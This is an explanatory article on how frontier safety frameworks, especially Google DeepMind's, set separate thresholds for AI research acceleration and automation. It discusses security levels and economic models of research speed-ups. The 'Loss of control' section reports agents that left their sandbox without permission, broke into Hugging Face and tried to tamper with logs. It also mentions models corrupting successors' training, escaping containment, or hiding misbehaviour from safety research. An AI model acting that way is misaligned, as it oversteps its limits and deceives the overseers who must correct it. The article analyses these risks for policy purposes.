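# AI that replaces AI researchers and AI that speeds them up: two separate danger criteria

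## Why AI research has danger thresholds of its own

The companies that build the most capable AI models publish safety policies that name in advance the abilities that would make a model dangerous without extra protection. Most of these abilities are obviously harmful, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or attack a power grid. Several companies also list skill at AI research, because AI that is good at it could bring the other dangerous abilities sooner and leave people with less influence over how they arrive. The harm is indirect, since finding a better training method hurts nobody in itself. In November 2026 Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, declared in a stock-market filing that it had met its own threshold for AI research. Anthropic based this on what it expects from future models rather than on what it has observed in current ones, according to the filing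 as quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026).

### What AI research consists of

AI research and development (AI R&D) includes work that makes AI systems more capable and work that makes them safer. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides it into four activities. First, researchers come up with ideas, such as a technique that might raise a model's scores or a guess about why it misbehaves, and decide which to test. Second, they design experiments, which in practice means writing and debugging code and collecting data. Third, they run the experiments. A small one may need little more than a command, but a large training run spreads over many machines, and someone has to watch it for signs of failure and step in if they appear. Fourth, they interpret the results, which inform the next round of ideas.

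Experiments also need time and compute, the processing power of large numbers of chips. A single training run can take three months or more (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*). An AI system that writes code ten times faster than a person does not make the chips run faster, so speeding up one activity may not speed up research as a whole by the same amount.

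AI has taken on more of the coding than of the other activities. Chan, Winter and colleagues cite Anthropic's own figures showing that AI's share of the company's approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. They also note that OpenAI's GPT-6 still fails some research debugging tasks that experienced people can finish in hours or days. There is less evidence on how well AI can choose research ideas. Chan, Padarath and colleagues point to an early experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks, in some cases more accurately than human experts.

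### How a frontier safety framework works

A frontier safety framework is a developer's published plan for handling severe risks from its most advanced models. Anthropic and OpenAI published the earliest ones in late 2023. At a May 2024 summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised to write their own, and by December 2025 twelve companies had published one, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Six of the twelve cover AI research in some form. California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large developers to publish a framework and explain what thresholds they use.

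The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), a survey by an industry body whose members include Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, describes danger thresholds as having an "if-then" structure. If a model has a certain ability, the developer needs certain safeguards before continuing. This lets a company commit to a response before the danger exists, when it has less to lose by promising.

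In its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google traces the main routes by which a model could lead to severe harm, then identifies the smallest set of abilities a model would need for one of them. That set is the capability threshold, or "Critical Capability Level". Google then uses early warning evaluations, which are tests that estimate how close a model is to the threshold. It sets an alert somewhat below the threshold because a model might otherwise cross it between rounds of tests. Under the framework's first version, from May 2024, Google aimed to test again whenever effective compute (a combined measure of model size, data, algorithms and processing power) had grown sixfold, and after every three months of fine-tuning, the further training that adjusts a finished model.

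When a model sets off the alert, the company draws up a response, usually centred on two kinds of safeguard. Deployment safeguards limit what users can get out of the model or what it can do on its own. Security safeguards protect its weights.

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model. The weights of the largest models fill terabytes of storage, and anyone who copies them can run the model without its maker's monitoring or filters. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research organisation RAND, explains that weights attract thieves because stealing them avoids the cost of training. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million, while running such a model costs an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens (fragments of words). The report defines five security levels, each by the strength of the attacker that the protection would probably stop.

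| Security level | Attackers it should withstand |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random |
| SL2 | Professionals who make a moderate or untargeted effort |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates, and insiders such as disgruntled employees |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

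In 2024 RAND judged that nobody could yet achieve SL5. The experts it interviewed agreed closely about the lower levels but much less about the upper ones. Some thought SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought nothing would seriously hinder the strongest states.

AI research ranks high on this scale. In February 2025, Google DeepMind (2025), Google's AI laboratory, revised its framework and recommended particularly strong security for models that cross its research thresholds. In the 2026 version, Google recommends level 3 for one of these thresholds and level 4 for the other. For models that can help an amateur towards a biological weapon or help with cyberattacks, it recommends only "2+", which is level 2 with added defences against insiders and well-resourced criminals. Google adds that the level 4 recommendation has to apply to the whole field, because one careful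 company cannot contain the ability by itself.

Security covers theft, but the developer's own early use of a model is a separate problem. A company can guard against a model helping with weapons largely at release, because the people it worries about are outsiders. With AI research, the most eager early user is the developer itself. Internal deployment, the use of a model inside the company that built it, may begin long before the public hears of the model, if the public ever does. Chan, Winter and colleagues warn that a company could automate much of its research without anyone outside seeing it. Google accordingly applies its deployment safeguards for weapons-related thresholds only to external release, but extends those for the research thresholds to "high-risk" internal uses, such as automating AI research.

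Once a model has crossed a threshold, Google also wants a safety case, which is an argument, open to assessment by others, that the company has reduced the severe risks to an acceptable level. For a model that could help with weapons, the argument might be based on how well the filters hold up and on what rival models already offer. For a model that can do AI research, it might be based on how the safeguards compare with the model's abilities, and on the model's propensities, meaning what it tends to do when it has the chance. Google's own governance bodies decide whether the argument is good enough, and the company acknowledges that such assessments often involve subjective judgement.

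### An indirect danger

Safety frameworks set danger thresholds only for a narrow class of risks. According to the Frontier Model Forum, the model should add something that existing tools do not, and the possible harm should be severe and widespread, have a credible path to happening, and either come fast or be hard to undo. The ability to do AI research does not fit these criteria neatly, because it leads to harm through other abilities. Google calls it a "cross-cutting risk factor", one that adds to several dangers.

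AI systems that can do research add to the research workforce. The larger workforce builds better AI systems, which add still more to the workforce. People in the field call this loop recursive self-improvement, though some keep the term for the point at which AI can train a more powerful successor without people. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *Policy can still work on short timelines* that the latest draft of the FRONTIER ACT, a bill in the US Congress, makes recursive self-improvement a new category of catastrophic risk.

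A loop of this kind can also peter out. Advances get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so the workforce has to keep growing merely to hold the pace. Chan, Winter and colleagues describe the balance with a single number, *r*, the returns to research effort once AI does all of the work:

- if *r* < 1, the growing difficulty wins and progress fades;
- if *r* = 1, the two cancel and progress keeps its pace;
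- if *r* > 1, the growing workforce wins and progress accelerates for as long as *r* stays there.

They cite central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI research. If *r* stayed in that range and nothing else slowed progress, the pace of AI progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half. Those are big assumptions. Experiments might need ever more compute as models grow, some tasks may resist automation, and long training runs would still take time. The authors call the evidence on compute mixed. The estimate also assumes full automation, which no company has reached.

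A much smaller speed-up would still matter, because protections against AI's dangers do not all speed up at the same rate. Chan, Winter and colleagues give the example of viruses and vaccines. AI could hasten the design of both, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine, ship it and inject it one person at a time. In computer security, defenders may keep up because they also work in software.

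AI that speeds up capability research could also speed up safety research. Chan, Padarath and colleagues note that society would benefit if, for instance, AI learned to forecast attacks before it learned to help with them, but they doubt that both kinds of research would speed up equally. Safety is harder to measure than capability, and a model that hides its misbehaviour can make safety work look more successful than it is. If automated research goes fastest where success is easy to measure, capability will tend to advance faster than safety.

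### Loss of control and proliferation

Two of the risks that AI research ability increases matter most for judging where a threshold should lie. One is loss of control, which means that people can no longer correct, stop or direct AI systems whose actions matter. AI research affects this risk directly because the people who build a model are best placed to notice that something is wrong with it. Chan, Winter and colleagues argue that as these people hand over the work, they lose chances to catch faults and, in time, their expertise as well. An AI system with aims of its own could then corrupt the training of its successor or escape the environment meant to contain it.

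An incident from July 2026 has been cited as an example of the second danger. OpenAI was running roughly 1,200 of its agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) on cybersecurity tests, each supposedly isolated from the rest. Agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and tried to tamper with the records of what they had done. Because this happened during a test of hacking skill, it is poor evidence of how AI behaves when it does research, but it does show that a leading developer could misjudge how well it had contained its own models.

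Proliferation is the spread of powerful models, or of the means to build them, to people who would misuse them or handle them carelessly. The most obvious route is theft or leakage of weights, and according to RAND, at least one model that was among the leading ones at the time had leaked irretrievably by 2024. Such a leak is more serious if the model can do AI research, because the thief can use it to help build a stronger model instead of being limited to the one they stole. The thief would still need a great deal of compute. Google included this condition in its 2024 reasoning, when it warned of what "any actor with adequate computational resources" might reach.

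Methods for improving AI systems can spread even if the model weights don't. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) deals with these methods, which exist in code, documents and people's heads. A person can pass some of them on in a short conversation. If AI produces such methods faster, there will be more of them to leak, and securing the weights does not protect them.

The defences against these two risks only partly overlap. Strong security helps to stop a model from copying itself to outside computers, but it does little about a model that the company itself has put in charge of research. A model that reliably obeys whoever runs it is less likely to escape control, but it is also the one a thief would most want.

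### Research autonomy and autonomous replication

The word "autonomy" has caused some confusion because developers have used it for two different abilities. Google's 2024 framework had a threshold for autonomous replication named "Autonomy level 1". A model would reach it if it could acquire resources by itself and use them to run more copies of itself on rented hardware. Google listed its AI research levels separately, under "Machine Learning R&D".

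Replication and AI research require different skills, so a model might be able to do one without the other. To replicate, a model has to get money, rent servers, install itself and keep the copies running, none of which requires it to improve on its own design. To do AI research, it has to find ideas and test them, which it can do entirely on the company's machines and at the company's expense. Google also associated them with different dangers. It feared that a replicating model in the wrong hands could scale up harmful activity that would be hard to control, while its concern about research ability was the spread of increasingly powerful systems.

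Company policies still differ on whether AI research and autonomy are separate threats. According to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Magic, a start-up that builds coding models, lists them separately, while Microsoft puts AI research under "Advanced Autonomy". Below, "autonomy" means research autonomy, which is AI doing AI research in place of people.

Even with replication set aside, a developer can choose what its research threshold measures. An autonomy criterion measures whether AI can do the research alone, while an uplift criterion measures how much faster research goes when people do it with AI. Google now has a separate level for each, and other companies have combined them in various ways.

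## Google DeepMind's separate levels for uplift and autonomy

Version 2.0 of the Frontier Safety Framework (Google DeepMind, 2025) gives each criterion a named level. A model reaches "uplift level 1" if it "can or has been used" to speed up AI development so much that AI progress is substantially faster than it was from 2020 to 2024, for example twice as fast. A model reaches "autonomy level 1" if it can fully automate the AI R&D pipeline, from research idea to finished model, at a competitive cost.

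The word "uplift" is slightly misleading here. It usually refers to researcher uplift, which is how much more a person or team produces with AI than without it. DeepMind's level is based on acceleration, the gain in the pace of AI progress. Faster coding does not make experiments run faster, so the level is harder to reach than its name suggests.

The autonomy level includes a cost condition, so a system that could do all of the research at ten times the cost of the staff would not reach it. DeepMind compares the system with people who use AI tools, which makes the test harder than a comparison with unaided people. The standard also rises as the tools improve, because the same salaries then buy more research.

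### From a ladder to two scales

The split goes back to the framework's first version, from May 2024. "Level 1" covered a model that could significantly accelerate research at a leading laboratory if used widely there, for example by tripling the pace of algorithmic progress (improvement in the methods for building AI). "Level 2" covered a model that could automate the whole pipeline at a fraction of the cost of human labour. Google thought this might allow "hyperbolic growth", meaning growth that accelerates so sharply that mathematically it becomes infinite at a finite date.

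The 3x example from 2024 and the 2x example from 2025 could describe much the same speed-up. The 3x refers to the pace at which methods improve, while the 2x refers to AI progress as a whole, which also comes from more computing power. If methods and computing power each contributed half of that progress, tripling the pace of methods alone would double the overall pace.

The numbers 1 and 2 had suggested a ladder, with full automation as the higher rung. In 2025, DeepMind made each level the first on a scale of its own. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) explains why the company keeps both. DeepMind expects acceleration and automation to appear together, but thinks that either could raise some of the risks by itself. It lists four such risks:

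- malicious actors find it easier to develop dangerous AI;
- developers come to depend on an AI assistant that subtly subverts their work;
- large gaps in research automation destabilise relations between states or concentrate economic power;
- AI progress outruns the people and institutions that oversee it.

DeepMind does not match each risk to a level. The second risk grows as people hand over more of the work to AI, and the fourth depends on speed, regardless of who does the work.

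In version 3.0, released in September 2025, Google renamed the levels "acceleration level 1" and "automation level 1" and rewrote both definitions. It left them unchanged in version 3.1, released in April 2026, which was the latest version listed on Google DeepMind's *Frontier safety* page as of late July 2026.

| Version | Level for the speed of AI progress | Level for replacing researchers |
|---|---|---|
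| 1.0 (May 2024) | Could significantly accelerate research at a leading laboratory, e.g. 3x algorithmic progress | Could automate the whole pipeline at a fraction of labour costs |
| 2.0 (February 2025) | Can accelerate AI progress substantially, or has done so, e.g. 2x the 2020–2024 rate | Can automate the whole pipeline at a cost competitive with people who use AI tools |
| 3.0 and 3.1 (September 2025, April 2026) | Has accelerated AI progress substantially from "historical rates" | Can automate the work of "any team of researchers at Google" that improves AI capabilities, at roughly comparable total cost |

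### "Has been used"

The 2024 wording covered what a model could do, and version 2.0 added what people had already done with it. Since version 3.0, a model reaches the acceleration level only when someone has used it to speed up AI development and AI progress has become substantially faster as a result.

One argument for this change is that a speed-up that has already happened should leave evidence, while a claim about what would happen if a laboratory used a model widely is hard to check. Google also expects acceleration to come from models built into how a company works, and testing the model alone would miss much of that.

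But the new wording undermines the purpose of a threshold, which is to have safeguards ready before the danger arrives. Under version 3.1, once a model has reached a research level, Google requires an approved safety case before using it for "high-risk" internal work, which includes automating AI research. Yet a model can reach the acceleration level only after people have used it for enough AI research to change the pace of progress. Read literally, the rule requires a safety case for that level only after the model has already accelerated research.

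Google's alert thresholds are meant to close this gap, and Google says that, "where appropriate", it applies safeguards before a model reaches a level. But an alert may not lead to new safeguards, because Google says it may instead move the alert threshold if it judges that the risk is still acceptable and the level still distant.

DeepMind has not so far applied the wording literally. In its report on Gemini 3 Pro, it quoted the "has been used" definition, then ruled the level out because the model was "not yet capable" of substantially accelerating AI progress. Lack of ability is a sufficient reason, but the current definition would also rule out a model that plainly had the ability if few people had used it yet, which would be a problem.

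### The missing number

Version 2.0 had a rough number, 2x, and a fixed comparison period, 2020 to 2024. Google dropped both in version 3.0, leaving only the terms "substantially" and "historical rates", which it doesn't define.

Dropping the fixed period may matter more than dropping the number. Suppose that AI progress sped up by a quarter every year. After three years it would be almost twice as fast as at the start (1.25 × 1.25 × 1.25 ≈ 1.95), but only a quarter faster than the year before. That would be about the doubling that DeepMind had in mind if the baseline were 2020 to 2024, but the speedup might never look substantial if the baseline were the most recent years, which also count as history.

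DeepMind gave the old 2x figure only as an example and never said how to measure AI progress, so two people could have agreed on 2x and still disagreed about whether a model had reached it. In the Gemini 3 Pro report, DeepMind describes the dangers of automated research as too abstract and too new to model with numbers, and says it set its levels where its research as a whole pointed to a need for stronger safeguards. That is a fair reason to doubt that the danger begins at exactly 2x. Still, an outsider with an estimate of the pace of AI progress could have used the number to challenge the company's verdict, which is much harder to do with the word "substantially".

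### "Any team"

The automation level used to cover the whole pipeline and now covers the work of "any team of researchers at Google focused on improving AI capabilities". "Any" could mean every team or at least one team. Google's definition is a statement, which favours "every team", just as "she can beat any player in the club" means she can beat every player. But an assessor has to turn the definition into a question, and "can she beat any player in the club?" can also mean at least one player.

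The two readings set very different thresholds. If the model must be able to replace every team, the level is close to full automation of capability research. If one team is enough, a model might reach it by taking over one narrow, well-defined job, such as making training code run faster, while people did everything else.

Google's reasons for the level fit the "every team" reading better. It warns that anyone with unrestricted access to such a model and enough computing power could soon reach abilities far beyond those at its other thresholds. DeepMind gave nearly the same warning in version 2.0, when the level still covered the whole pipeline, and the warning would be odd for a model that could replace only one small group. But Google does not specify in the text which reading it intends, and a company under commercial pressure would have a reason to prefer "every team" because it delays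 costly safeguards.

Automating "every team" may still not automate the whole pipeline. The definition covers research teams that work on capabilities, but it does not mention safety researchers or the managers who allocate chips and decide which projects to stop. A model might be able to do each team's work and still be poor at running the teams as one programme. However, a team is easier to assess than a pipeline because it has known tasks and a budget.

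Google also relaxed the condition on cost. In 2024 the AI had to cost a fraction of what people cost, in 2025 its cost had to be competitive, and now its "all-inclusive" costs need only be about comparable. Google no longer specifies that the people in the comparison use AI tools, though a Google research team today presumably does.

### What each level triggers

Google recommends stronger security for automation than for acceleration. For acceleration it recommends security level 3, because it expects much of the speed-up to depend on the systems around the model, which someone who stole the weights would not get. Level 3 measures may include making sure that no one can access the weights alone. For automation it recommends level 4, because a stolen model could do the research by itself. At that level Google would also isolate the weights and strengthen security at its data centres.

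Google can comply with its framework without following these recommendations. It can instead accept security that matches or exceeds what other developers apply to similar models, or decide that the benefits of releasing the weights openly outweigh the risks. If its competitors had all stayed at level 2, Google could apply only level 2 security to a model that automates research.

The safeguards on use are the same for both levels. They may include limits on what the model can access, monitoring of its actions, audits, and training that makes it more likely to follow its developer's intentions.

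Under version 2.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind required an approved safety case only before making a model generally available. That version treated AI research as a misuse risk, alongside weapons and hacking. Version 3.0 extended the safety case requirement to all external deployment and to "large scale" internal deployment. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) explain in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* that models at these levels might act in ways that nobody directed, and that developers would probably integrate them into further AI development.

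In version 3.1, Google replaced "large scale" with "high-risk". The new term can cover a small deployment with access to something sensitive, such as the company's security systems, which the old term might have missed. But it requires more judgement, because grading the risk of what users do with a model is harder than counting the users. Google also merged AI research and misalignment (AI systems acting against their developers' intentions) into a single category, and added a lower level for models able to evade basic oversight.

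Google can develop a model further without an approved safety case. If its governance bodies rejected a safety case, the company would have to keep the model away from high-risk work but could continue training it. The security condition still applies during training. In the two earlier versions, Google (2024) and DeepMind (February 2025) wrote that the company might pause development if safeguards were not ready. Google left that passage out of versions 3.0 and 3.1.

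Google commits to fully assessing a new model before its first external deployment. It also describes lighter checks during development, but sets no deadline for fully assessing a model that its own researchers already use. Testing before release suits weapons-related abilities, but a model could speed up the company's AI research for months before its full assessment.

None of these safeguards slows research down. In version 2.0, DeepMind acknowledged that the research levels might require more than security and limits on deployment, so that safety measures and institutions could keep up with faster progress. It said it was looking for suitable responses, but version 3.1 still relies on the same two kinds of safeguard. If a model reaches a level and poses a serious risk that the company has not contained, Google also "aims" to share relevant information with governments.

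### Google's own research as evidence

For most dangerous abilities, Google has to assume that attackers will try harder than its testers did to draw the ability out of a model, so it interprets its tests cautiously. For AI research, it does not expect any other group to put in significantly more effort than it does. It therefore says it may use its own progress in accelerating research, as well as test results, to judge whether a model is near a level.

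This suits the acceleration level, which now depends on AI progress having sped up. A company's records of how long its projects take and how much of the work its models do come closer to showing this than benchmarks, which cannot show it. For automation, the same records would show which jobs people still do, but not whether they do them out of need or habit.

The drawback is that the company holding the best evidence has a product that depends on the result. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary by a member of the research organisation GovAI, welcomes much of the latest version but criticises its lack of outside accountability. Google does not specify when outside experts will take part, what they will see, or who inside the company can block a deployment. These gaps affect every threshold but matter most where outsiders cannot run the test themselves.

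### Gemini models against the two levels

In November 2025, DeepMind reported that Gemini 3 Pro had reached neither level. It based both conclusions on RE-Bench, a set of seven machine learning research tasks that each take a person several hours. DeepMind left out two tasks that need internet access and gave the model sixteen two-hour attempts at each of the other five. On two tasks the model scored roughly twice as high as earlier Gemini models, but its overall score was substantially below the alert threshold.

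A low RE-Bench score is fairly direct evidence about automation, because a model that does poorly on short, well-defined research tasks cannot replace a research team. To reach its verdict on acceleration, DeepMind also had to argue that RE-Bench covers only a narrow part of what researchers do, so a model with a low score is unlikely to speed up AI progress as a whole. But the benchmark measures what a model does alone, and a model that fails alone can still help people a good deal. DeepMind's inference is reasonable for a weak model but becomes less so as companies build their models into everyday research. A high score would not settle the question either, since RE-Bench leaves out so much of the job.

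Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026), which covers a newer frontier model, adds an assessment of how far AI has automated research inside the company. It finds that AI research has not accelerated significantly from end to end, and that AI is automating some components of the work while people remain involved. The first finding bears on the acceleration level and the second on the automation level, so DeepMind now looks at the two questions separately instead of inferring one answer from the other. The report places this assessment under "Loss of Control", whereas early in 2025 DeepMind had filed AI research under misuse.

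In Argon's executive summary, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *Gemini 4 Argon*, DeepMind says it cannot rule out that the model is approaching three thresholds, which concern cyberattacks, biological weapons and the ability to evade oversight. Neither research level is on the list, which suggests that DeepMind does not think Argon is close to either.

The terms "significant" and "end to end" leave room for considerable acceleration in parts of the work, and DeepMind's framework sets no numerical threshold for that acceleration. thezvi points out that developers increasingly run a variety of tests and then judge the results as a whole, which works only if the company takes the spirit of its rules seriously. He finds the three leading companies' decisions reasonable so far, but complains that none of them will make firm commitments.

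## How AI can meet one criterion and not the other

AI could double the pace of research while people still do part of every project, or it could replace every researcher without making research much faster. Google DeepMind expects faster AI progress and automated research to arrive together, and they may well do so, but neither guarantees the other. Simple arithmetic shows when each can happen alone. A convenient bar for the uplift criterion is a doubling, which is DeepMind's old example, and the bar for the autonomy criterion is that AI can do all of the work.

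### When AI does only part of the work

Suppose that research consists of many tasks, all of them necessary, and that AI takes over some of them. Let *s* be the share of working time that those tasks used to take, and *k* the number of times faster that AI gets through them. A job that used to take one unit of time now takes 1 − *s* for the tasks people still do, plus *s*/*k* for the tasks AI does. This gives a formula that computer engineers know as Amdahl's law:

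labour speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*)

If AI does 80% of the work ten times faster, the job takes 0.2 + 0.08 = 0.28 of the old time, so labour speeds up 3.6 times. If AI also does the last 20% ten times faster, labour speeds up ten times, nearly triple the speedup from automating 80%.

The tasks left to people limit how much AI can speed up labour. With 80% automation, even infinitely fast AI could not speed it up more than five times, because people would still need a fifth of the old time. Raising AI's share to 90% at the original speed gives a slightly larger speedup of 5.3 times. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), an economic model of AI research, includes both kinds of improvement. In the model, better technology gets more research out of each chip and shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do.

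Both numbers are easy to overestimate. Since *s* is a share of time, AI that writes 80% of a company's code does not do 80% of its research. If people spend an hour explaining a task to the AI and fixing the result, that hour counts as human work.

### Adding compute

Research also needs compute for experiments. A simple rule for combining the two inputs is

pace of research = √(*L* × *C*)

where *L* is research labour and *C* is compute, both measured relative to today, so that each starts at 1. Doubling both inputs doubles the pace, while doubling only one raises it by about 40%. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), a model of how companies divide their chips between customers, capability research and safety research, uses a square root for compute too, so a company needs four times the research compute to go twice as fast.

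AI can meet the uplift criterion, a doubling of the pace, well short of full automation. With the chips held fixed, doubling the pace takes four times the labour, which AI working at ten times human speed would supply once it did about 83% of the work. If it did 80%, labour would rise 3.6x and the pace 1.9x, just short of a doubling. If it did all of the work, labour would rise 10x and the pace 3.2x. But AI can also automate everything and still miss the uplift criterion. If it did all of the work at only three times human speed, the pace would rise 1.7x.

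DeepMind's doubling referred to the pace of AI progress as a whole. To achieve that, progress in methods alone might have to triple in pace, and labour would then have to grow ninefold. AI could provide even this increase without full automation, by doing 90% of the work a hundred times faster.

### When labour cannot stand in for compute

Under the square-root rule, more labour always helps. Ten thousand times the labour would make research a hundred times faster on the same chips, which is hard to believe if progress depends on running experiments. Economists often use a more general formula, the constant-elasticity function:

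pace = (*a* × *L*^ρ + (1 − *a*) × *C*^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

The weight *a* is roughly labour's share of research spending at the start. The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how readily one input can replace the other, and ρ (rho) expresses the same quantity in the form the formula uses. If σ is above 1, enough labour can make up for any shortage of compute. If σ is exactly 1 and the weights are equal, the formula becomes the square-root rule. If σ is below 1, the scarcer input limits total output, and at 0, extra amounts of one input are useless without matching amounts of the other, like left shoes without right ones.

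Take a labour weight of 0.4 and an elasticity of 0.5. Then ρ is −1 and the formula simplifies to

pace = 1 / (0.4/*L* + 0.6/*C*)

As labour grows without limit, 0.4/*L* approaches zero. With compute fixed at 1, the pace approaches but never exceeds 1/0.6, or about 1.67x. Even if AI replaced every researcher, with any number of AIs working at any speed, research would still be less than twice as fast.

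| What AI does | Labour | Pace, square-root rule | Pace, elasticity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% of the work, 10x faster | 3.6x | 1.9x | 1.4x |
| 90% of the work, 10x faster | 5.3x | 2.3x | 1.5x |
| All of the work, 10x faster | 10x | 3.2x | 1.6x |
| All of the work, without limit | No limit | No limit | 1.67x |

The ceiling also depends on labour's weight, *a*. At this elasticity it is 1/(1 − *a*), so a doubling is possible only if *a* is above one half. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. With that weight, the ceiling would be 1.5x.

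### How far compute limits AI progress

Whether full automation would bring a doubling therefore depends heavily on σ, and the evidence does not even settle whether σ is above or below 1.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to salaries over those years, so companies should have shifted strongly towards it if it can easily replace labour. By this measure they did, since compute per employee rose by about 2.6% for every 1% that wages rose relative to the price of compute. That implies an elasticity of 2.58, and therefore no ceiling on the pace of research.

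But a company may need experiments close in size to its largest training runs, and those get more expensive as models grow. When Whitfill and Wu counted these near-frontier experiments instead of raw compute, the estimated elasticity fell to −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but the figure is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra labour achieves nothing without extra experiments. The same 27 yearly observations therefore support opposite conclusions, depending on whether the second input is raw compute or near-frontier experiments.

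The data are also thin. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a 2024 press report about OpenAI. This could badly distort their estimate for near-frontier experiments if the true ratio changed over time, though not if it was constant at some other value. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, cite a later estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. The two sources may define research differently, but the gap shows how little outsiders know about how AI companies divide their compute.

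One reason to expect a tight limit is that labour and equipment usually complement each other elsewhere in the economy. Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, pointed to an estimate of 0.7 for the elasticity of substitution between them in American manufacturing. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note, disputes the comparison but calculates that, with equal weights on the two inputs, 0.7 would cap the pace of software progress at about six times today's. The range of estimates across the economy would give caps from about 2x to 100x.

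Another reason is that better methods may need larger training runs to be of much benefit. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that much past progress in algorithms helped large models far more than small ones. If automated researchers kept inventing methods of this kind while training compute did not grow, the new methods would bring smaller and smaller gains.

Forethought gives several reasons why compute might bind less in AI research than equipment does in a factory:

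- Most estimates come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, while AI could multiply research labour by thousands or more.
- Over longer periods labour replaces capital more easily, because industries reorganise around whatever is plentiful. AI researchers might reorganise their work in weeks.
- The estimates count additional workers but not smarter ones. Eight AI researchers in a small survey guessed, at the median, that progress would go six times faster if every researcher were as good as the best.
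- More efficient algorithms make experiments cheaper, so the same chips can run more of them.

A sceptic can reply to the last point that only near-frontier experiments count, and that efficiency gains do not allow more of them because companies use the gains to train larger models. Forethought responds that algorithms have kept improving over the past decade even though the largest training runs have grown faster than the supply of chips, so the world has been able to run fewer and fewer near-frontier experiments. This is a good argument against a strict limit, but not a decisive one, because researchers may have coped by learning more from small experiments, and nobody knows how far that can go. Chan, Winter and colleagues note that researchers can already extrapolate from very small experiments, but that these may reveal little about what works at ever larger scales.

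Some newer evidence suggests that thinking can save compute. *TasteVal* (2026) compares AI systems with human experts on their judgement about experiments. Claude Opus 5 got more value from a given amount of experimental compute when it had a larger budget for thinking, though the thinking itself also uses compute. A setup that extended thinking beyond the model's maximum setting cost 53% more and was only 1.38 times as efficient, with a confidence interval from 0.86 to 2.18, so the extra thinking may not have improved efficiency.

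The disagreement is greatest over the effect of very large numbers of AI researchers. Chan, Winter and colleagues estimate that OpenAI could run the equivalent of about 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, if expert-level AI took no more compute to run than today's models. They divide the roughly 10 trillion tokens that OpenAI can generate in a day by the 500,000 tokens that a model uses to do a day's worth of human research. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), on how AI might advance beyond human ability, calls it a strong assumption that even hundreds of thousands of artificial researchers would make a negligible difference. Forethought finds any ceiling below 10x implausible and thinks σ is most likely between about 0.83 and 1. However, it describes its note as rough and grants that a sceptic could accept a low ceiling.

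Even if σ is within Forethought's range, the near-term speed-up could be modest. With σ at 0.83 and a labour weight of 0.4, full automation at ten times human speed would raise the pace of research only 2.2x, and 80% automation at that speed would raise it 1.6x. Far more labour would raise it further, towards a ceiling of about 13x.

Ho and Whitfill, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, argue that the existing data are too unreliable and that experiments are the best way forward. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute, then comparing their progress. This would be expensive, so they also propose a cheap substitute, asking research managers how much more they would achieve with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both.

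### What a model can do and what has happened

The formulas describe AI that a company already uses, but a model may also have an ability that nobody uses. Cunningham and colleagues call AI research "automatable" when AI can make improvements as good as those of human researchers at the same cost. People might still do the research for years afterward, because companies adopt AI slowly or regulation requires human researchers.

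Google's "has been used" wording applies only to its acceleration level, so a finished model that the company had not yet put to work could meet the automation level but not the acceleration level.

Outcomes also depend on how much a company chooses to use its models. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute spent on running AI for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months (quoted in Cunningham et al.). If research sped up over that period, part of the gain might have come from heavier use rather than better models.

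### A gain for researchers is not the same gain in progress

Researcher uplift corresponds to *L* in the formulas, while acceleration is the resulting pace. In April 2026 Anthropic's technical staff reported that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, made them about four times as productive. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a commentary by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, says the claim is hard to interpret. It offers one exact meaning: Anthropic would value the model as much as having each technical employee work four hours for every one they work now. On that reading, labour has quadrupled, so the pace doubles under the square-root rule and rises to 1.4x under the constant-elasticity function from the table.

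Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety report that accompanied the model, put the overall gain "well short of" 2x. Both figures can be right, as METR (2026), a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, points out in a research note on Anthropic's coding output. Under one set of assumptions about how AI speeds up different kinds of code, METR calculates a researcher uplift of 2.33x to 2.66x, which corresponds to an acceleration of about 1.5x to 1.6x under the square-root rule.

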